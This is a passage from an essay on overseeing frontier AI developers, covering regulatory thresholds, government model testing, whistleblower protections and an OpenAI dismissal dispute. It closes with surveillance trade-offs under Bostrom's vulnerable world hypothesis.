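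David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that large companies write to keep out small ones. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) quotes his argument that big companies can absorb the fixed costs of such rules, but the businesses now building many small, specialised models could not. If an evaluation costs $10 million, Anthropic would hardly notice, but a company with $5 million could not pay for it.

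A law could exempt small companies. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, applies its strictest requirements only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. Such a threshold answers most of Sacks's objection about cost. However, VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates also worry about smaller models, especially those that anyone can download and modify, and a threshold leaves these unmonitored.

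Existing American laws mostly require disclosure. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed that developers also publish regular risk reports and have at least one qualified outside evaluator review them. Mandatory government testing would go further but could still be weak. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examined a framework in which CAISI, the government's testing agency, would have to evaluate models before release but could not block them. If CAISI missed its deadline, the company could go ahead, so a staff shortage at the agency could allow models to be released untested. The institute suggests that with only about five leading developers, government assessors might be faster and more independent than a new private assessment industry.

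The European Union can already compel AI companies to submit to monitoring. Its AI Act covers general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. Providers of the most capable ones must test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The law presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, and order a provider to restrict or withdraw it. Fines can reach 3 percent of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

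The Commission's authority depends mainly on a company offering its model in the EU. It is less clear what it could do about a model that an American company uses only for its own research, and several of the 2026 incidents began in such use. The law also excludes military and national security uses. The EU's AI Office, which does this work, had only about 125 staff for all its tasks in 2025, so it too will have to rely on outside experts.

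### Whistleblowers

Employees already know much of what an inspector would have to find out. A whistleblower, an employee who reports wrongdoing to the authorities or the public, resembles a Stasi informant in some ways. Both can attend meetings that leave no record and know their colleagues well enough to tell whether they are joking or discussing a real plan.

Whistleblowers differ from Stasi informants in other ways. They nearly always volunteer, and often lose their careers as a result, whereas the Stasi chose its own informants and distrusted volunteers. They usually report on an employer with far more power than they have, while informants reported to a powerful ministry on neighbours and colleagues who had very little. Democratic states also protect whistleblowers by law; Stasi informants were protected mainly by secrecy. However, a regulator cannot send a whistleblower to find something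 out.

Legal protection for whistleblowers has gaps. California's SB 53 forbids AI developers from punishing certain safety staff for reporting a substantial danger of catastrophe to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or someone in the company with the power to act on it. The law does not list private evaluators such as METR among these recipients. The gap would be wider under an international agreement, because a government may treat an employee who talks to foreign inspectors as a spy.

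A dispute at OpenAI shows how uncertain the position of such employees can be. In October 2026 the company confirmed that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Chan (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, reports both sides. OpenAI said an investigation had found that the researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals were unrelated to safety concerns or speaking out.

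Korbak reported being told that the reason for the dismissal was how Korbak had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face attack. Korbak replied that "talking to METR" was the job. According to the researchers' letter, Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details from materials before sharing them. Balesni believes OpenAI dismissed the three for putting safety before its short-term interests.

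OpenAI did not say which information it meant, so outsiders cannot tell whether the three were careless with real secrets or lost their jobs for being too open with an investigator. A company does need some rules on what its staff may pass on. But the case shows a weakness in voluntary inspections, because the company that invites the inspectors also decides what its employees may tell them.

The dismissals may discourage other employees whichever account is right. Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026) quotes the researchers' letter to OpenAI's safety committees and others. They wrote that their former colleagues had become afraid to speak and to work in ways that had been normal until the week before.

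If 50 people know about a serious violation and each independently has a 2 percent chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or 64 percent. If fear halves each person's chance, the overall chance falls to 39 percent. Automation could lower it even more than fear does. If AI agents take over most of the research and only five people know about the violation, the chance is 10 percent even if nobody is afraid.

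### If many small groups could build dangerous systems

These methods work best while there are few developers, and the number may grow. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. If this continued, matching a model that costs $1 billion to train today would cost about $244,000 in eight years, even if chips got no cheaper. Such a training run might no longer need a large data centre, and anybody with an open-weight model can skip most of the training. Watching six companies would not be enough if a small group could then do catastrophic harm.

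Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* considers this kind of situation in general and compares inventing things to drawing balls from an urn. So far people have drawn mostly beneficial balls and some mixed ones. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nuclear weapons need rare materials and large factories, but nobody knew this until physicists worked it out. If it had been possible to make a nuclear bomb from sand in a kitchen oven, a few angry people could have destroyed city after city.

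The hypothesis is that technological progress will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world changes in important ways. Bostrom defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in economic output that lasts over a decade. Today's world is dangerous because states can't reliably prevent crimes that almost everyone condemns, no authority can solve global problems, and people's motives vary so widely that some would cause destruction even if they would suffer greatly for it.

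Bostrom considers several ways to avoid disaster. Countries could try to prevent the dangerous invention, but they would all have to recognise it in time and hold back. They could try to change people's motives, but halving the number of people who want to cause a disaster hardly helps if one person is enough. That leaves much stronger policing, including the neck-worn tags described at the beginning, and global cooperation to make sure no country opts out.

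At Bostrom's estimate of $140 per person a year, watching 8.2 billion people would cost about $1.15 trillion a year. At $50 an hour, $140 pays for less than three hours of an investigator's time, so software would have to do nearly all the watching. If the software wrongly flagged one person in 10,000 each day, there would be 820,000 false alarms a day. About 15,600 reviewers could check them at five minutes each. But somebody training a dangerous model looks much like any other programmer, so each check could take much longer. At two hours each, the checks would take about 374,000 reviewers.

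Missed cases would be more serious. If one person in a million wanted to use such a technology, that would be 8,200 people, and a system that stopped 99 percent of them would miss 82. The Stasi could overlook an opposition group for months without much consequence. In the world Bostrom describes, one missed person could destroy a city, and an officer would often have only minutes to act.

The system could also do terrible harm if it worked. A government could turn it on protesters and block their bank cards or travel before they leave home. A tyranny with such tools might never fall. Bostrom acknowledges this danger and warns that building the means of total control is a risk even if nobody intends to use them. His argument is conditional, and he does not recommend putting a tag on everyone now, but he thinks states might prepare to expand surveillance quickly in case a black ball appears.

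Whether such a system is worth having depends on two risks that nobody can estimate well. Let p be the chance that the world is vulnerable in Bostrom's sense, s the chance that the system would then prevent the disaster, q the chance that it leads to lasting tyranny, and t how bad that tyranny would be as a fraction of the disaster. The system does more good than harm only if

p × s > q × t.

If p is 10 percent and s and t are both one half, the system is worth accepting only if the chance of tyranny is below 10 percent. Anyone who thinks that most governments would eventually abuse the system should therefore reject it, unless they also consider a black ball almost certain. In that case they should accept the system even if abuse is quite likely.

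Narrower measures may avoid part of this choice. Governments can control things that a dangerous project needs, such as large numbers of chips or synthetic DNA, without listening to everyone's conversations. Amodei also argues that carefully built AI systems are likely to be among the best tools for defending against dangerous ones. How well this works depends on the threat. Engineers can sometimes fix a software flaw within hours, but making and distributing a vaccine takes months.
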